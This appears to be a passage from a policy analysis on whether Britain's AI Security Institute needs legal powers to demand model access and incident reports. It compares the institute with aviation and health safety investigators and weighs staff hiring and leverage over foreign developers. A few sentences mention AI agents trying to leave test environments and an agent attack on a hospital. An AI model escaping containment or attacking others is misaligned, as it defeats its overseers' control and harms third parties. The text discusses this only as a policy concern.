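Part of each delay can arise because the developer does not know what its own agents have done. A duty to report within 72 hours would not shorten that part if, as in New York, the 72 hours begin only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. An outside investigator with a right to see the logs might shorten it. In Britain, MPs could only write letters. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan what reporting requirements covered the Hugging Face attack and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons'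 *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, The Business Times reported. The announcement is not a statute, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that did not report an incident.

AISI could settle much of the dispute by publishing a log. For each major model, the log would record when AISI asked for access, when it got access, how many serious weaknesses it reported and how many remained at release. It could leave out technical details. If developers gave AISI every major model at least three weeks before release for a year, and fixed every serious weakness before launch, there would be little reason to compel them. Several refusals, or the release of a model with a known weakness that let users obtain a nerve agent recipe, would show that voluntary cooperation was not enough. MPs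 can't easily collect this information themselves. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September.

### Whether people tell an investigator less when it has powers

Giving a body the power to compel developers might leave it knowing less than before if they became less frank with it. Older safety bodies have tried to avoid this by separating the power to demand evidence from the power to punish.

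| Body | Can it demand evidence? | Can it punish what it finds? | Protection for people who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Yes | No | Courts cannot use its accident reports in lawsuits for damages |
| NASA's aviation reporting system | No | No | NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator normally cannot use the reports |
| England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body | Yes | No | The law makes witnesses' statements confidential |
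| AISI | No | No | Whatever AISI agrees with the developer |

The transport board can subpoena manufacturers but generally prefers to work with them, and recipients usually follow its recommendations. It invites the companies involved in a crash to send engineers to help establish the facts, but it excludes lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. A company that breaks the rules can lose these privileges. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation into a door panel that blew off a 737 in flight, because Boeing had discussed unpublished details with journalists. The board said it would subpoena any further records it needed.

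The Boeing investigation also shows that answers can be hard to get even with legal powers. Two months after the accident, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that Boeing had not provided the names of 25 people who worked on its doors. Boeing supplied the names the same day. Homendy then warned that the attention to individual workers might discourage them from talking to investigators, and she protected their identities. The board could not punish those workers, but their employer could, and federal prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation. Candour seems to depend more on who else can get hold of a statement than on whether the investigator can demand it.

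The waiver of penalties that encourages pilots to use NASA's reporting scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar limit would make sense for AI. A developer could report, without risking a fine, that an agent had tried to leave its test environment, but could not use the scheme to escape liability for a break-in that harmed a hospital.

NASA's experience also shows that it is hard to tell from voluntary reports whether a problem is getting worse. Pilots choose whether to report, so a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. A risk body that relied on voluntary reports would have the same difficulty judging whether AI agents were escaping more often.

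England's health safety investigator is the closest model for an institute with the power to demand information. It became an independent statutory body in October 2023. Its staff can enter hospitals, demand documents and require people to answer questions, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. In return, the law forbids them to disclose what witnesses tell them except in limited circumstances, such as a serious and continuing danger to patients. Others who want the material must apply to the High Court, which must consider whether disclosure would deter people from speaking in future investigations. The body publishes its findings and can require a written response to its recommendations.

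Patients' groups objected to this protection because an injured patient may never see what a nurse said about the treatment. In AI, the equivalent might be a company that was attacked by an agent and needs the developer's account to sue. A compromise would keep interviews confidential but leave the original logs available to a court, so that the developer couldn't hide a fact just by mentioning it in an interview.

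All these precedents concern individuals more than companies. A pilot may speak freely once there is no risk of losing a licence. An AI company consults its lawyers about what to disclose, and it also worries about its rivals and its share price. Suppose developers have 40 near misses a year. Under a voluntary scheme they report 20 of them fully. Under a compulsory scheme they report 36, but their lawyers remove the useful detail from half, which leaves 18 full accounts. The institute would receive more reports but learn slightly less. If confidentiality persuaded the companies to keep the useful detail in three quarters of the compulsory reports, the institute would have 27 full accounts, seven more than under the voluntary scheme.

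Australia may provide a test of legal powers. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these duties. A parliamentary committee then recommended that regulators should not be able to use certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Neither the announcement nor the recommendation has changed the law yet.

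Evidence may come sooner from England, where a July 2025 review by Penny Dash recommended moving the health investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Ministers accepted this, and the investigator would remain a distinct branch. If the move goes ahead and NHS staff become less willing to talk to the same investigators under the same confidentiality rules, that would be good evidence that closeness to a regulator reduces candour. If they remain as willing after the move, the fear that AISI would lose developers' trust by passing its findings to a regulator would look exaggerated.

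### Whether powers would drive experts away

AISI has about 100 staff, and those below its senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star. Many staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic when he joined and missed an enormous rise in its value. They evidently did not join for the money, but may care about public service, early access to models, or influence over what governments do. A legal power would probably threaten only the early access.

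Pay at regulators is harder to compare. In 2024 the EU AI Office offered technology specialists contract posts with basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month. That is less than a third of AISI's maximum, but it is a starting salary, and EU staff also receive allowances and pay EU tax instead of national income tax. If the AI Office finds it harder to hire than AISI does, its pay scale is a more obvious explanation than its power to issue fines.

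Ofcom's experience suggests that legal powers do not generally deter industry experts from joining a regulator. Britain's Online Safety Act became law in late 2023 and gave Ofcom the power to fine companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. By then, Ofcom had nearly 350 people working on online safety, including some who had left senior jobs at those companies. But Ofcom mostly needs people who understand content moderation and law, who are far more common than people who can test a frontier model.

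The clearest evidence of how a power to require information affects hiring and retention would come from AISI itself, if Parliament gave it that power and left its pay scale unchanged. AISI would need to compare applications, refused offers and resignations in the two years before and after the change. It would also have to account for developers' salaries, because a rise in them could draw staff away whatever Parliament did.

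### Whether one state can bind foreign developers

Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so any British rule would have to work mainly on American companies. A state can attach conditions to sales in its territory, wherever the seller is based. The EU's AI Act does this, and the British government's clause on AI incidents may also reach developers abroad. A foreign developer will usually accept a condition when:

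- cost of complying < profit from sales in that country + penalties that the state could collect

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $1 billion a year in Britain and $10 billion worldwide. It would accept a testing rule that cost it $50 million a year. If the rule also delayed its launch in Britain alone by a month, it would lose about $83 million more but would still stay. But if Britain demanded a change to the model that reduced profits elsewhere by $1.5 billion, the developer would make more by leaving Britain or selling an older model there. A medium-sized country can therefore require tests and reports more easily than it can change how a company trains its models.

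Italy showed in 2023 that one country can make such a condition work. At the end of March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had explained how it used data, given people a way to object and added an age check. These changes cost OpenAI little compared with losing the Italian market. The case is weaker evidence that Italy could have forced OpenAI to delay a model worldwide.

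Penalties are less useful against a company with no sales in the country that fines it. In 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no British customers, about £7.5 million for collecting photographs of people in Britain from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the commissioner lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. By then the dispute had lasted more than three years and had mainly settled the question of jurisdiction. A frontier developer with British customers and offices would be easier to fine, but a company that published an open-weight model from abroad might be as hard to fine as Clearview.

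Developers can respond to regulation by withholding a product from the market. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU or Britain. Fortune (2025) listed Sora among several AI products that European regulation had delayed, though it reached both markets at the end of February 2025.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, measured how common this is. Its dataset covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in Britain. The report attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, but calls this judgment tentative because it had to rely on public sources. The usual obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with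 personal data.

Smith uses the 7% figure to warn that the government's new clause could cause Britain to lose access to the models it depends on. The report offers only limited support for this. Britain never waited for the model that led a widely used capability ranking, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. The companies did not delay any public release in either market during the first five months of 2026. The report also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the EU could not yet enforce the relevant rules during the period studied, so the report cannot show how developers will react to a regulator that can demand a model or recall it.

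Competition makes a developer's threat to leave less credible. According to Raconteur, when the EU could not get Mythos, OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5, which AISI thought might be, on one measure, the strongest model it had tested. A government that lost one developer's model could often buy a comparable one from another, at least while several companies were close to the frontier.

The American government is a more serious threat to access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how it ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order affected countries with strict AI laws as well as those with none. British MPs later warned that Britain could lose access to critical technologies "at the whim of its partners" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). Light regulation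 does not protect Britain from such an order, though a dispute over a British law could make one more likely.

Several states together could bind a developer more easily than one. The Australian committee suggests that developers who train models abroad could meet its requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes. If Britain, Australia and the EU accepted the same test, a developer would pay for it once and would lose all three markets by refusing. All three would have to agree on what the test covered and trust one another with secret results.

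The EU and Britain already provide a comparison of compulsory and voluntary access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos five months after Anthropic announced it and GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Before release | September 2026, about five months after the announcement |
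| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Within about a week after release |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access at release | No access at release |

So far Britain has had earlier access than ENISA, without any legal right to it. But this comparison does not yet test the EU's powers, because the Commission's AI Office holds them and ENISA does not. The new powers may also have had little to do with ENISA getting access in September, since Anthropic had agreed to it in principle in June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

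A fair test would follow every major model released after 2 August 2026 for at least a year. It would record when AISI and the AI Office each got access, what they could examine, and when customers in Britain and the EU could use the model. Legal powers would look worthwhile if the AI Office could examine as much as AISI, at least as early, and EU customers waited no longer than British ones. The voluntary approach would look better if AISI kept its lead in access and developers began to launch in Britain first. The test would exclude models that the US government withholds from both Britain and the EU, because they can't be used to compare British and European rules.
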